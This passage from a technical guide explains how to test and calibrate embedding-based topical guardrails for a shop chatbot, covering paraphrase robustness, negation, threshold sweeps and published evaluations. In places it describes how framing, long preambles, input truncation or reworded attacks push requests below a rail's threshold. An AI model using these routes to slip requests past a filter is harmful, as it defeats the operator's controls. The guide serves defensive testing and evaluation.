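The first encoder is a close relative of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default in NeMo Guardrails. It scores lower than Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the original wording but loses slightly less when the wording changes. In a separate comparison of encoders of different sizes from three families, the gap between original and rewritten texts, including translations, stayed at around five points in most cases. A developer who switches to a larger encoder can expect better scores overall, but not a much smaller drop from rephrasing.

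Poor rewrites could explain such losses, so Frank and Afli had people rate a sample. The paraphrases averaged 4.07 out of 5 for making the intended change while keeping the meaning. For most kinds of rewrite, the embedding moved only slightly less when the rating was higher (a correlation of about −0.2). So embeddings moved considerably even when people thought the meaning was intact.

The size of the loss still depends on which model does the rewriting. For three encoders, style changes by the main model, Gemma 3, lowered scores by 5.9 points, while those by a smaller Qwen3 model lowered them by 3.1. Paraphrases lowered them by 4.0 and 2.3 points, respectively. No single number describes robustness to paraphrase, and customers will rephrase in ways that neither model did. The style results still matter to developers because customers' messages are often less tidy than the sentences developers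 tend to store.

On the benchmark's two intent datasets, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 92.8% to 87.8% (BANKING77) and from 88.3% to 85.0% (MassiveIntent, a set of requests to voice assistants). All-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell much further, from 91.3% to 76.8% and from 85.1% to 73.5%. However, translation accounts for a third of the weight in these scores, and it lowered this English-only encoder's scores by 29 points on average across the English datasets. Rephrasing by the shop's English-speaking customers would probably cause a much smaller drop.

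An earlier benchmark by the same researchers, *PTEB* (2025), used paraphrases alone, and average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. *PTEB* also reports that one set of longer texts seemed more robust, while paraphrases of short sentences relied heavily on swapping synonyms. The paper calls this a qualitative observation, so it is weak evidence, but it makes sense because two new words make up a third of a six-word message. Stored examples and chatbot messages are usually short.

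A loss of a few points of accuracy may understate the problem for a rail with a threshold. Suppose a paraphrase lowers a message's similarity score against the right example from 0.90 to 0.72, and every other example scores below 0.50. A system that chooses the closest intent still classifies the message correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but a rail with a threshold of 0.75 misses the message.

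### Framing and the length of a message

The text around a request can lower its similarity score even when the request itself is worded the same. An encoder produces one embedding for the whole message, so when a question is inside a story, the embedding reflects both. This happens when a customer asks the chatbot to play a character who is deciding how to vote, or gives a long account of her week before making her request.

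The effect depends partly on pooling, the step that turns many vectors into one. An encoder splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each. It may then average these vectors or use just one of them. According to *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), which compared four encoders on scientific papers, the recommended method for Gemini Embedding and the Qwen3 encoders is to use the last token's vector. For SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific texts, it is to use the vector of [CLS], a special token usually placed at the start.

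Averaging makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a political question has eight tokens, each with the vector (1, 0), and the story around it has *k* tokens, each with the vector (0, 1). The average points in the direction (8, *k*), so its similarity to a stored example at (1, 0) is

8 / √(64 + k²)

The question is the same in all three messages, but the similarity falls from 1 with no story to 8/10, or 0.80, with six tokens of story and 8/17, or about 0.47, with fifteen. Real encoders are less mechanical, because each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, and training can give the question more influence than its length suggests. But the comparison step still doesn't score the question separately from the rest of the message.

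The position of the surrounding text matters too. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents and removed parts of them, then compared the new embeddings with the originals. Changes at the start lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. Sentences also mattered less the further they were from the start. If this holds for chat messages, a story before the question should obscure the question more than the same story after it. The study tested documents, though, and 12.3% is the largest difference it reports, so the effect on a three-sentence message may be small.

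In newer work by Frank and Afli, Gemma 3 expanded texts to about four times their original length on average. One sentence about a man playing a guitar became a paragraph with sunlight, dust motes and a possible concert. These expansions lowered three encoders' scores by 3.9 points on average, about as much as paraphrasing did. But Llama-Nemotron-8B gained 2.5 points on English texts, so a developer can't assume that longer messages always score worse.

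None of these tests isolates role-play framing. The expansions elaborate on the original subject, whereas a role-play adds a character, a setting and often an instruction to the chatbot. The irrelevant text inserted into documents in the 2024 study is closer to role-play, but it wasn't a story built around a request. Role-play probably lowers scores, but these tests don't show how often it would lower a message's score below a threshold.

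Encoders also have a maximum input length, and many systems cut off any text beyond it, so that text has no effect on the embedding. With a limit of 256 tokens, for instance, a political question that comes after 300 tokens about a broken kettle would not affect the score. The language model that writes the reply usually has a much higher limit and may well answer the question. Before relying on a rail for long messages, a developer should check the encoder's pooling method, its length limit, and how the software handles text over that limit.

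Framing can also cause false matches. If a customer spends four sentences on her election-night party before asking when the bunting will arrive, her message may be embedded close to the political examples, because her question contributes only a small part of the embedding.

### Negation, quotation and shared vocabulary

The bunting message matches because it is mostly about an election. Many other false matches likewise occur because the customer mentions something the rail forbids without asking for it, and the encoder represents the things people mention better than what they say about them.

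Negation is the best-studied case. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the pair "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have opposite meanings but a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with a negated version. Most of the general-purpose encoders tested failed to score the paraphrase much higher than the negated version. This is one example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't establish a failure rate.

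In models that match text with images, the text encoder registers the word "not" fairly consistently. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured this by subtracting the embedding of a phrase from the embedding of the same phrase with "not" in front. The difference had a length of 0.31, compared with 1 for the full embedding. It also pointed in a similar direction for different phrases, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the differences.

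A shift of that size hardly affects the score. A straight-line distance of 0.31 corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. If a shop's encoder behaved the same way, adding "not" would lower a message's score by about 0.05, and almost any practical threshold would still accept the message. This fits the earlier result that most negations were closer to the name of the intent they negated. The embedding contains information about the negation, but its similarity to one stored example barely reflects it.

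*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports similar results for two models that match text with sound, CLAP and WAVE-7B. A negated query was at least as close to its positive counterpart as to a true paraphrase. In WAVE-7B, negating a concept moved the embedding about an eighth as far as replacing it with another concept.

The same study also swapped which concept was negated. A shop's equivalent would be "I want to know about my parcel, not the election" and "I want to know about the election, not my parcel". The study's pairs had an average similarity of 0.90 in WAVE-7B. A deny-side rail would probably treat the two shop messages alike, although only one customer is asking about politics. Models built for sounds and images may differ from text-only encoders, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to an intent rail.

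*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested how well current text encoders handle search when documents that contradict the originals are added to six collections. It measured how well the top 20 results covered both the original facts and their negations. Some decline was likely, since the same number of results had more to cover. On one collection, a coverage score that penalises repetition fell by 0.27 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and by 0.25 for a recent Jina encoder, compared with 0.13 for BM25, a long-established word-matching method. On a simpler measure of how many facts the results covered, the three methods fell by similar amounts. Newer encoders evidently still have trouble with negation in search, but the study doesn't measure how often they would assign a negated message to the wrong intent.

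None of these studies tests quotation, but it should cause similar errors. A customer might write, "Your chatbot refused to answer 'Who should I vote for?' Is it broken?" The message contains the stored example in full, and only the words around it show that the customer is reporting a fault. If the encoder averages token vectors, the quoted words contribute as much as if the customer were asking the question. Complaints about a deny-side rail are particularly prone to this error, because people who complain about a refusal tend to repeat what they asked.

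Shared vocabulary is a milder version of the same problem. "Do you sell ballot boxes for a school election?" is a question about stock. An encoder uses context, so it can often tell a birthday party from a political party, but this message really does involve an election. As with the request to return the mug, a stored example about the shop's own business could outscore the political ones. If the shop has stored no such example, the rail may well give this message a higher score than it gives the one from the customer with her ballot paper.

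## Testing the boundary and choosing a threshold

A developer has to measure whether the question about ballot boxes outscores the customer's message about her ballot paper, because the result depends on the encoder and the stored examples. The test needs one set of messages that express the intent and another set that don't, and people have to label both before anyone looks at a score. A tester can then count missed and false matches at any threshold.

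### Writing down what the intent covers

"Ask about politics" seems clear until someone has to label "Did the new import tax put your prices up?" The question concerns a government policy, but a shop may be happy to answer it. If the labellers guess differently, the measured error rate will partly reflect their disagreement. The developer should therefore write a definition first and use it to settle the awkward cases. The shop's might read:

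- The intent covers requests for voting advice, for election predictions, and for opinions on parties, politicians or policies.
- A request still counts if the customer puts it in a story or asks the chatbot to play a character.
- Questions about political merchandise, opening hours on election day and earlier refusals fall outside the intent.
- A question about how a tax affects the shop's prices falls outside it. A question about whether the tax is a good idea falls inside.

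In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the team had guidelines for its own company's data but none for three public datasets, so for those it gave GPT-3.5 each intent's name and training messages and asked for a definition. This makes sense for an old dataset that has no guidelines, but it is a poor way to start testing a new rail, because a definition drawn from the stored examples has the same gaps they do. The shop's three political examples mention voting, beliefs and the president. A definition based on them might leave out policy questions, and the test would then count a missed policy question as a correct result.

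### Collecting messages on both sides

The shop's test set needs six groups of messages:

| Group | Example | Should the rail match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrase | "Which party deserves my vote?" | Yes |
| Indirect request | "Polling day's tomorrow and I still can't make up my mind" | Yes |
| Framed request | "In my story a shop assistant tells a customer how to vote. What does she say?" | Yes |
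| Ordinary traffic | "Do these trousers come in a longer leg?" | No |
| Near miss | "Do you deliver on election day?" | No |
| Harmless role-play | "Talk like a pirate and tell me where my parcel is" | No |

The pirate role-play is a control. A rail that matched every story and every assigned character would score very well on framed requests, and only testing it on harmless role-play would show that it was matching the framing rather than the intent.

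Real conversations are the best source of test messages. The 2025 team took 6,492 messages from its chatbot's past conversations and labelled each by hand with one of 42 intents. The public datasets it used also came from live chatbots, including one for a mattress retailer, and their test sets contain many messages that fit no intent. But a new chatbot has no logs, and even a busy shop may receive only a few messages a month that hint at politics, so people have to write the remaining test messages.

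Near misses are the hardest to write well. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that experts make small edits to a test item that change its correct label. An editor could turn "Who should I vote for?" into "Who should I vote for in your product-of-the-year poll?" Most of the words stay the same, so a wrong result on the second question is probably a problem with the boundary itself. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every item right, so a rail that matched both questions would fail the set even though it was right about one of them.

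Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to watch a model's output while writing, because the edits then drift towards that model's weaknesses. The shop's editor shouldn't see similarity scores, or the set may be biased against one encoder when the developer later compares two. For many datasets, one person produced around 1,000 edited items in about a week, so the effort is modest. Even so, passing a contrast set doesn't prove that a boundary is in the right place, since nobody can write every message near it.

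Language models can supply paraphrases cheaply, but the developer should use several models and mix in some human writing. In Frank and Afli's tests, the losses from paraphrasing nearly halved when a different model did the rewriting.

### Checking that each rewrite kept or lost the intent

A person then needs to check every rewrite against the written definition. Labellers should see the message but not its score or the label its writer intended. A shop could have three people label each message, let them answer "unsure", and take the majority vote, as Zhang and colleagues did. It could then set aside messages without a clear majority.

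It is worth recording how often the labellers agree. In that study, all three agreed on whether a message could imply the intent for 79% of messages, but on whether it did so explicitly for only 62%. A tester can therefore expect other people to read some indirect requests as direct. The label "political" will be more reliable than the label "direct" or "indirect".

Counting any possible hint, as that study did, is probably too broad for a rail. Asking whether politics is the most likely reading is better, because a shop wouldn't want to refuse every customer who could conceivably have meant something political.

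A few wrong labels usually change the miss rate only slightly. If a rail misses 36 of 60 indirect requests and 4 of those 36 turn out not to be political, the miss rate falls from 60% to 57%. But among ordinary messages, a good rail may match only one in a hundred, and a single wrong label can account for the entire result, so someone should reread every ordinary message the rail matches.

### Keeping rewrites of one message together

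The developer now divides the messages into three groups: example utterances to store in the rail, tuning messages for choosing the threshold, and test messages for the final count. All rewrites of one source message must go into the same group. If the rail stores "Who ought I to vote for?" and the test includes "Who should I be voting for?", a match shows only that the encoder recognises a near-copy.

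The same goes for people's habits of phrasing. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), Larson, Mahendran and colleagues put all of each crowd worker's in-scope queries in the same split and divided the out-of-scope queries by the prompt used to collect them.

NeMo Guardrails has its own test for topical rails, but its default split is weaker. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_topical*, the tool holds out 30% of the user messages in the developer's configuration as its test set. If a developer wrote ten variations on one sentence, the held-out ones will closely resemble those that remain. Every test message also belongs to a defined intent, so a shop that had stored only political examples couldn't use this test to find false matches.

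### Out-of-scope data and CLINC150

Most messages that the politics rail should leave alone have nothing to do with any stored intent. The standard public dataset of such out-of-scope messages is CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues built. It has 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries per intent. Another 1,200 queries, including "how are my sports teams doing" and a question about an extended zip code, fit none of the intents. Of these, 100 are for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

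Crowd workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by mistake, when they were trying to write for one of the 150 intents. Others came from prompts based on subjects from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, and the team used at most four queries from each prompt to keep the set varied. Only about 69% of the queries from prompts aimed at out-of-scope subjects were out of scope, and checking them took someone who knew all 150 intents. A shop with forty intents has a smaller version of this problem, since a message that looks irrelevant may belong to an intent the labeller has forgotten.

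The dataset's main measures are accuracy on the 150 intents and out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries that the system recognises as such. Classifiers in the original study reached 96% accuracy, but the best recall was only 66%. Larson and colleagues worried less about a system rejecting a valid query, because the fallback would prompt the user to try again. That priority is reasonable for an allow-side rail with cooperative customers, but not for a deny-side rail.

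*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses CLINC150, with encoders from the same family as NeMo Guardrails' default. However, results on CLINC150 don't always include its out-of-scope queries. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a study of sorting texts into categories, kept them in its test set of 5,500 queries but found that two earlier papers had dropped them.

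Most of these queries are too easy, which is a more serious limitation for a rail. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found four related to banking and none to credit cards, so a banking chatbot could reject nearly all of them by subject alone. To get harder queries, they took 15 banking intents and removed 5 that resembled the others. For instance, they removed questions about when a bill is due and kept questions about how much the bill is. They then used the removed intents' messages as out-of-scope data, and the classifiers' confidence on them was close to their confidence on valid messages.

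A developer can use this trick without writing new test messages. If the shop has separate intents for returning and exchanging an item, the developer can remove the examples for returns, send the rail some return requests and count how many it labels as exchanges. These requests are realistic near misses for exchanges, but the result describes a rail with one fewer intent than the shop's.

### A worked example

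Suppose the shop collects 200 political and 200 non-political messages and runs them through its deny-side politics rail in embeddings-only mode, with a named fallback intent. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Messages | Matched at 0.75 | Matched at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrases | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Indirect requests | 60 | 24 | 15 |
| Framed requests | 40 | 22 | 15 |
| **Political messages missed** | **200** | **64 (32%)** | **90 (45%)** |
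| Ordinary traffic | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Near misses | 60 | 27 | 21 |
| Harmless role-play | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| **Other messages wrongly matched** | **200** | **32 (16%)** | **24 (12%)** |

The rail's average error rates depend on how many messages of each kind the tester collected. At 0.75, the rail misses 10% of direct paraphrases and 60% of indirect requests, so the average miss rate of 32% describes neither kind well. It wrongly matches 1% of ordinary messages and 45% of near misses. On average, 0.80 looks worse because the rail misses 13 percentage points more of the political messages and wrongly matches only 4 points fewer of the others, but a different mix of messages could change that comparison.

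To estimate what customers would meet, the tester has to weight the groups by how common they are. Say the shop receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 are political: 90 direct, 8 indirect and 2 framed. Of the other 9,900, near misses make up 1.5% and role-play 0.5%. The expected monthly errors are then quite different:

| | At 0.75 | At 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Political messages missed | 15 | 25 |
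| Customers refused by mistake | 169 | 56 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the rail wrongly matches under 2% of messages that aren't about politics, but these messages are so much more common than political ones that they account for about two thirds of all refusals. Raising the threshold now looks attractive, since it spares 113 customers a needless refusal and lets through about ten more political messages.

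This weighting assumes that customers write as they usually do. Someone who keeps trying until the chatbot gives a political opinion will settle on whichever wording works, so the 60% matters more than any average for that person.

### How far to trust the counts

Each count comes from a sample, and small samples can mislead. A confidence interval shows how far. The Wilson interval suits this purpose because it behaves sensibly for small groups and for rates near zero. For a proportion *p* among *n* messages, it is

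(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate if the messages are a random sample. The rail matched 24 of 60 indirect requests, so *p* is 0.4 and the formula gives (0.432 ± 0.128) / 1.064, or about 29% to 53%. The rail might catch over half of such requests or fewer than a third. With four times as many messages and the same proportion, the interval would be about half as wide, at 34% to 46%.

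At a threshold of 0.80, 15 of the 60 messages match, with an interval of 16% to 37%. Raising the threshold from 0.75 removed 9 matches, an estimated loss of 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 26. The intervals for the two thresholds overlap, but this doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, because both counts come from the same 60 messages and raising the threshold can only remove matches.

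Even these intervals are too narrow if the messages aren't independent. Sixty rewrites of 12 source messages carry less information than 60 separate messages, because if the rail misses one rewrite, it will probably miss others like it. In a bad case, the rewrites might carry only as much information as 20 independent messages, and the interval for a 40% match rate would run from 22% to 61%. A developer with limited time should collect more source messages before making more rewrites of each.

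Estimating the rates of rare errors takes the largest samples. The figure of 113 spared customers depends almost entirely on one ordinary message, which matched at 0.75 but not at 0.80 and represents 97 of those customers. The interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 17 to 530 customers a month. Ordinary messages are easy to get from logs, and if 20 of 2,000 matched, the interval would be 0.6% to 1.5%, which is narrow enough for the shop to plan around.

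NVIDIA's topical test runs at most three messages per intent by default. Even if all three succeed, the confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 44%.

### Sweeping the threshold

A tester doesn't need to run the rail again for each threshold. It is enough to record each message's highest score and the intent of the example that produced it, then count the errors at every value from, say, 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. This is a threshold sweep. The intent has to be in the record because no threshold will match a political message whose nearest example is about returns. Here are four rows from a sweep of the invented data:

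| Threshold | Political messages missed | Other messages wrongly matched | Indirect requests matched (of 60) | Near misses matched (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 33 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 16% | 24 | 27 |
| 0.80 | 45% | 12% | 15 | 21 |
| 0.85 | 60.5% | 7.5% | 8 | 14 |

In every row, the rail matches more near misses than indirect requests. As in the two-dimensional example, no threshold can fix that. A tester who sees this pattern should examine the examples or the encoder instead of adjusting the threshold further. If the pattern is absent, the developer can use the sweep to choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missed requests against the harm of false matches.

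Published studies tend to use a fixed rule to choose the threshold. In the 2021 study of near misses, it was the value that gave the highest sum of accuracy on valid messages and recall on out-of-scope ones. A similar rule for the shop, minimising the sum of the two error rates, would select 0.70 from these four thresholds. That rule gives a 1-point change in either rate equal weight, although one point could mean either a single political message a month or 99 other customers, depending on the rate.

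It is better to write the costs down. Let *q* be the share of messages that express the intent, and *M* and *F* the weighted rates of missed and false matches at threshold *T*. With costs *c*ₘ for a missed match and *c*ᶠ for a false one, the expected cost per message is

q · cₘ · M(T) + (1 − q) · cᶠ · F(T)

For the shop's expected traffic, a threshold of 0.75 is better than 0.80 only if a missed political message is at least eleven times as bad as a needless refusal. A shop that fears a screenshot of its chatbot endorsing a candidate might judge it that bad. But if the one ordinary match was a fluke and the match rate for ordinary traffic is the same at both thresholds, the ratio falls to about one and a half. The developer should therefore collect more ordinary messages before deciding how much worse a missed message is.

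#### Separate thresholds for separate intents

A single threshold will probably be too low for one intent or too high for another, because some intents have more varied messages than others. Customers ask where a parcel is in a few standard ways, so genuine parcel questions may all score above 0.85, while the scores of genuine political questions are spread over a much wider range. Intents also differ in how much harm a missed or wrongly matched message does.

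NeMo Guardrails nevertheless has one threshold for the whole mode, defined as a single number in NVIDIA's *UserMessagesConfig*. Software with a threshold for each rule, such as the vLLM router described earlier, gives the developer more control but needs more data. With 20 tuning messages for an intent, one or two odd ones can shift the best value considerably. Research systems often use one threshold for all intents. *DROID* (2025), for example, uses a single calibrated value to separate known intents from everything else. A sensible compromise is to start with a shared threshold and give an intent its own only if its own sweep clearly shows that a different value works better and it has enough messages to support one.

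#### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

On 1 September 2026, API7 scored the same 250 test messages with five encoders to compare how they spread their scores, as it reports in *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*. With English examples and messages, the highest score for an ordinary, unrelated request was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 would refuse no ordinary messages with the first encoder and 55% of them with the second. API7 didn't test the default encoder in NeMo Guardrails, so none of its values can serve as a starting point for that encoder.

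Developers also need to run a new sweep when they change the examples. Adding an example can raise a message's highest score but can never lower it. A deny-side rail that grows from 3 examples to 30 at the same threshold will therefore match at least as many messages as before, including harmless ones. API7 advises developers to recalibrate whenever the examples, the traffic or the encoder changes.

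### Counting errors after the fallback has run

The worked example is for a rail with a named fallback intent. Without one, a language model labels the messages that score below the threshold, so the sweep no longer measures the rail's errors.

Imagine that the model correctly labels 50 of the 64 political messages below 0.75 and 70 of the 90 below 0.80. It also mislabels a few harmless messages as political, 4 at the lower threshold and 5 at the higher. The results then become:

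| | At 0.75 | At 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, named fallback | 32% | 45% |
| Missed, language model decides | 7% | 10% |
| Wrongly matched, named fallback | 16% | 12% |
| Wrongly matched, language model decides | 18% | 14.5% |

With the model as fallback, raising the threshold adds 3 points of missed matches instead of 13 and still removes 3.5 points of false matches. The fallback may therefore change which threshold is better, even though every score is the same. The tester should use the sweep to find two or three candidates, then run the tuning messages through the whole rail at each one and count the resulting labels. A language model may label the same message differently between runs, so it makes sense to repeat the run.

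The count should include only errors in the user's intent label, which NVIDIA's topical test reports separately from errors in the bot's next step and final wording. The test's `similarity_threshold` setting is separate from the rail's threshold. When the language model writes a label of its own, such as "ask for voting advice", the test can replace it with the most similar defined intent if the two are close enough. The test might then count a success even though the refusal flow wouldn't have run in the live chatbot.

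A separate test of the final replies is still useful because those are what customers read. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a tool that compares each reply with an expected one, such as a refusal. A language model judges whether they match, and people check a sample of its verdicts and any that were inconsistent. In NVIDIA's demonstration on 215 conversations, the chatbot scored 75% without guardrails, so a developer also needs to run the test with the rail off to measure how much the rail adds.

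### API7's calibration procedure

API7 publishes a calibration procedure for its AISIX gateway that starts with sample messages and moves to live traffic. The developer first creates the guardrail but leaves it disabled. In the cloud version, a test panel shows a text's score against each list, the closest example, the threshold and the verdict. The developer scores texts that the guardrail should block and texts it should let through, then picks a threshold between the two sets of scores.

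The panel scores text using the saved settings, so unsaved changes have no effect. Unlike the gateway, it also scores a pasted conversation as one text, so the developer should test one message at a time. The panel never sends the text through the gateway, so its verdict doesn't show that the guardrail covers the right model or customers.

In API7's example of an allow list for shop support, on-topic messages scored from 0.309 for a question about an order's status to 0.574 for one about delivery. Off-topic messages scored at most 0.180. The example threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups, but the order question clears it by only 0.009. A threshold near 0.245 would leave similar room on both sides, and a slightly reworded order question would be more likely to get an answer.

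In the second stage, the developer turns the guardrail on in monitor mode, which records scores for real traffic without blocking anything. The developer should look at all the scores, including those of messages the guardrail would have allowed. If the threshold is just above the highest score of any customer message, the log of would-be blocks stays empty, and the guardrail looks as if it never ran. Scores can also be missing because a call to the encoder failed or a message contains only an image. The open-source version has no test panel, so its users start in monitor mode with a placeholder threshold. Once the scores support a threshold, the developer switches to blocking and keeps watching the scores.

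Monitor mode is the most valuable part of the procedure because it tests the rail on real user messages. But scores alone don't show which messages were political. AISIX's score records include the example's position in the list but not the text of the example or the message, so the developer needs a separate record of the text to label a sample.

The sample has to include messages with low scores, because reviewing only the would-be refusals will turn up false matches but no missed ones. If 9,000 messages in a month score below 0.60, the shop could label 300 of them at random. Two political messages among the 300 would suggest about 60 in the full 9,000, although the confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 216. Labelling a larger share of the messages just below the threshold makes better use of the labellers' time, because missed matches are likely to be more common there. The tester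 then has to weight the results from each band of scores by the number of messages in that band.

### Signs of a bad test

An easy test set can make the shop's rail look excellent. On the full set in the worked example, the rail missed 32% and wrongly matched 16% at a threshold of 0.75. With only the direct paraphrases and ordinary traffic from that set, and their scores unchanged, it would miss 10% and wrongly match 1%. The first thing to check in a supplier's test results is therefore whether the test set included near misses. A single overall accuracy figure often hides their absence.

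If all the test paraphrases come from a single generator, the test can be too easy without the tester noticing. A model asked for a hundred rewrites tends to repeat a few patterns, often in tidy sentences that lie close to the stored examples. To check for this, the tester can ask colleagues to write 50 paraphrases without seeing the examples, then compare the rail's miss rates on the two sets. If the rail misses 10% of the generated messages and 25% of the human ones, the generated set was too easy.

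The threshold may also have been tuned on the test messages, as in API7's September measurement. For each encoder, API7 took the lowest threshold that refused at most 5% of 40 harmless messages (two messages). The false-match rate on those 40 therefore can't exceed 5%. It could easily be higher on new messages, since the confidence interval for 2 in 40 extends to about 16% even without tuning. Larson and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their threshold on validation data and reporting results on separate test queries.

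Test messages also become less useful with reuse. If a developer stores some of the missed messages as new examples, those messages will match perfectly in the next run, and similar ones will do better too. The miss rate will fall even if the rail hasn't improved on other messages, so each round of changes needs to be tested with some messages the developer hasn't seen.

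## Judging what published evaluations show

An easy test set can make a rail look better than it is, in published results as well as in a shop's own. Published tests also measure different things. Before relying on a published percentage, a developer should find out what the software compared, who wrote the messages, whether those messages should have matched, and at which step the testers counted errors.

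Results vary widely across three evaluations. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports how accurately the toolkit identifies intents. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) reworded known attacks so that they would score lower in a similarity check. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot answers and recorded how often safety classifiers' verdicts changed.

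| | NVIDIA | Chang and colleagues | Pinneri and Louizos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test compared | A label from a language model with the developer's label | A message with about 2,400 stored attack prompts | A verdict on an answer with the verdict on its paraphrase |
| Source of the messages | Two public chatbot datasets | Attack collections, reworded by a language model | A language model, plus two sets written by people |
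| Side of the boundary | Only messages that fit an intent | Attacks; harmless prompts in a separate test | Both sides, sorted by the classifier's own score |
| Where the testers counted errors | Intent, next step and reply | After each check and in the final answer | The classifier's verdict |

None of the three evaluations tested a NeMo Guardrails rail in embeddings-only mode, so developers who use that mode have to work out which parts of each result apply.

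### NVIDIA's accuracy on intents

Rebedea and colleagues turned two public datasets into chatbots by giving each intent a canonical form and a simple flow. One dataset has 77 intents from questions to a bank, and the other has 76 from small talk. The team held out at most three messages per intent, which gave 231 banking messages and 226 chit-chat messages. It then stored one example per intent, three, or all the rest. These are the results for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from June 2023:

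| Examples per intent | Banking: intent | Banking: next step | Chit-chat: intent | Chit-chat: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 65% | 73% | 82% | 85% |
| All | 77% | 83% | 89% | 90% |

These results are for the toolkit's default path, where stored examples affect the outcome only if they are among the five included in the model's prompt. With one stored example per intent, those five all show different intents, and the right one may be missing. Storing more examples per intent gives the right one more chances to appear. The scores don't separate search failures from model failures, so they can't show how accurate it would be to use the nearest example's intent without the model.

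NVIDIA concludes that developers need at least three examples per intent for good performance. That advice applies to the default path, but three examples might be far too few in embeddings-only mode.

The samples are also small. The 95% Wilson interval for 77% of 231 messages is 71% to 82%. More importantly for a rail, each intent contributed only three messages, so the model could nearly always mislabel one intent without lowering the average much.

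#### Why the next step scores higher than the intent

With one example per intent on the banking dataset, the model chose the right next step for 63% of messages but the right intent for only 50%. So for at least 13% of messages, it got the intent wrong but the next step right. This can happen when the model generates a sensible new intent label that matches no flow, then generates the right next step itself.

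This is a benefit for a bank's assistant, and NVIDIA presents it as one. But the intent columns are more useful to a developer judging an intent rail. The next-step figures include recoveries that depend on the model guessing well, which a fixed rule is supposed to avoid.

Banking scores depended on the wording of the prompt as well as the model. A more compact prompt raised text-davinci-003's score from 77% to 86% on banking intents, but only from 89% to 90% on chit-chat.

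#### Exact labels and similar labels

Another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, got 38% of banking intents right when its label had to match the developer's exactly. It got 73% right when the test replaced any label the developer hadn't defined with the most similar defined one, provided the similarity was above 0.6.

| Model | Banking, exact label | Banking, similar label | Chit-chat, exact label | Chit-chat, similar label |
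|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% | 44% | 56% |
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% | 89% | 89% |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% | 80% | 82% |
| text-bison | 85% | 92% | 63% | 75% |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

The 0.6 figure applies to pairs of short labels, such as "ask about card delivery" and "ask when card arrives", so it is not a useful guide for setting the threshold of an embeddings-only rail.

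The extra 35 points for gpt-3.5-turbo come from messages where its label was close in meaning to the right one but worded differently. In a live chatbot, a rule applies only if the model produces the label the developer wrote, so the 38% figure better reflects how often a rule for a banking intent would have applied. The 73% is more useful for judging whether the model could tell the intents apart.

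The replacement can't lower a score, because it only affects labels that match no defined intent, and those already count as errors. The drop for gemini-1.0-pro from 89% to 88% therefore presumably comes from variation between runs, and differences of a point or two in these results probably mean nothing. There is a much larger discrepancy for dolly-v2-3b, where Rebedea and colleagues report 65% for exact labels on chit-chat and the documentation now lists 80%.

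#### What the tests leave out

The evaluation page for version 0.22.0 includes no tests of embeddings-only mode, out-of-scope messages or reworded messages. NVIDIA's release notes for versions 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 list no new intent evaluation. The published results therefore don't include a false-match rate for unrelated messages.

The messages also come from datasets for ordinary chatbots, and nobody wrote them to avoid a rule. The newest models in the results date from a March 2024 update. A current model would probably copy labels from the prompt more reliably, which would help most where the gap between exact and similar labels is large. It's much less clear how it would do when the search returns no example of the right intent.

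In Frank and Afli's evaluation, which appears to use the same banking dataset, the small encoder All-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 91.3% on the original wording, compared with 77% for text-davinci-003 in NVIDIA's. This doesn't show that the encoder is better at recognising intents. A classifier that picks from 77 fixed intents can't lose points by inventing a label, and NVIDIA's score comes from only 231 messages.

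### When one figure covers both errors

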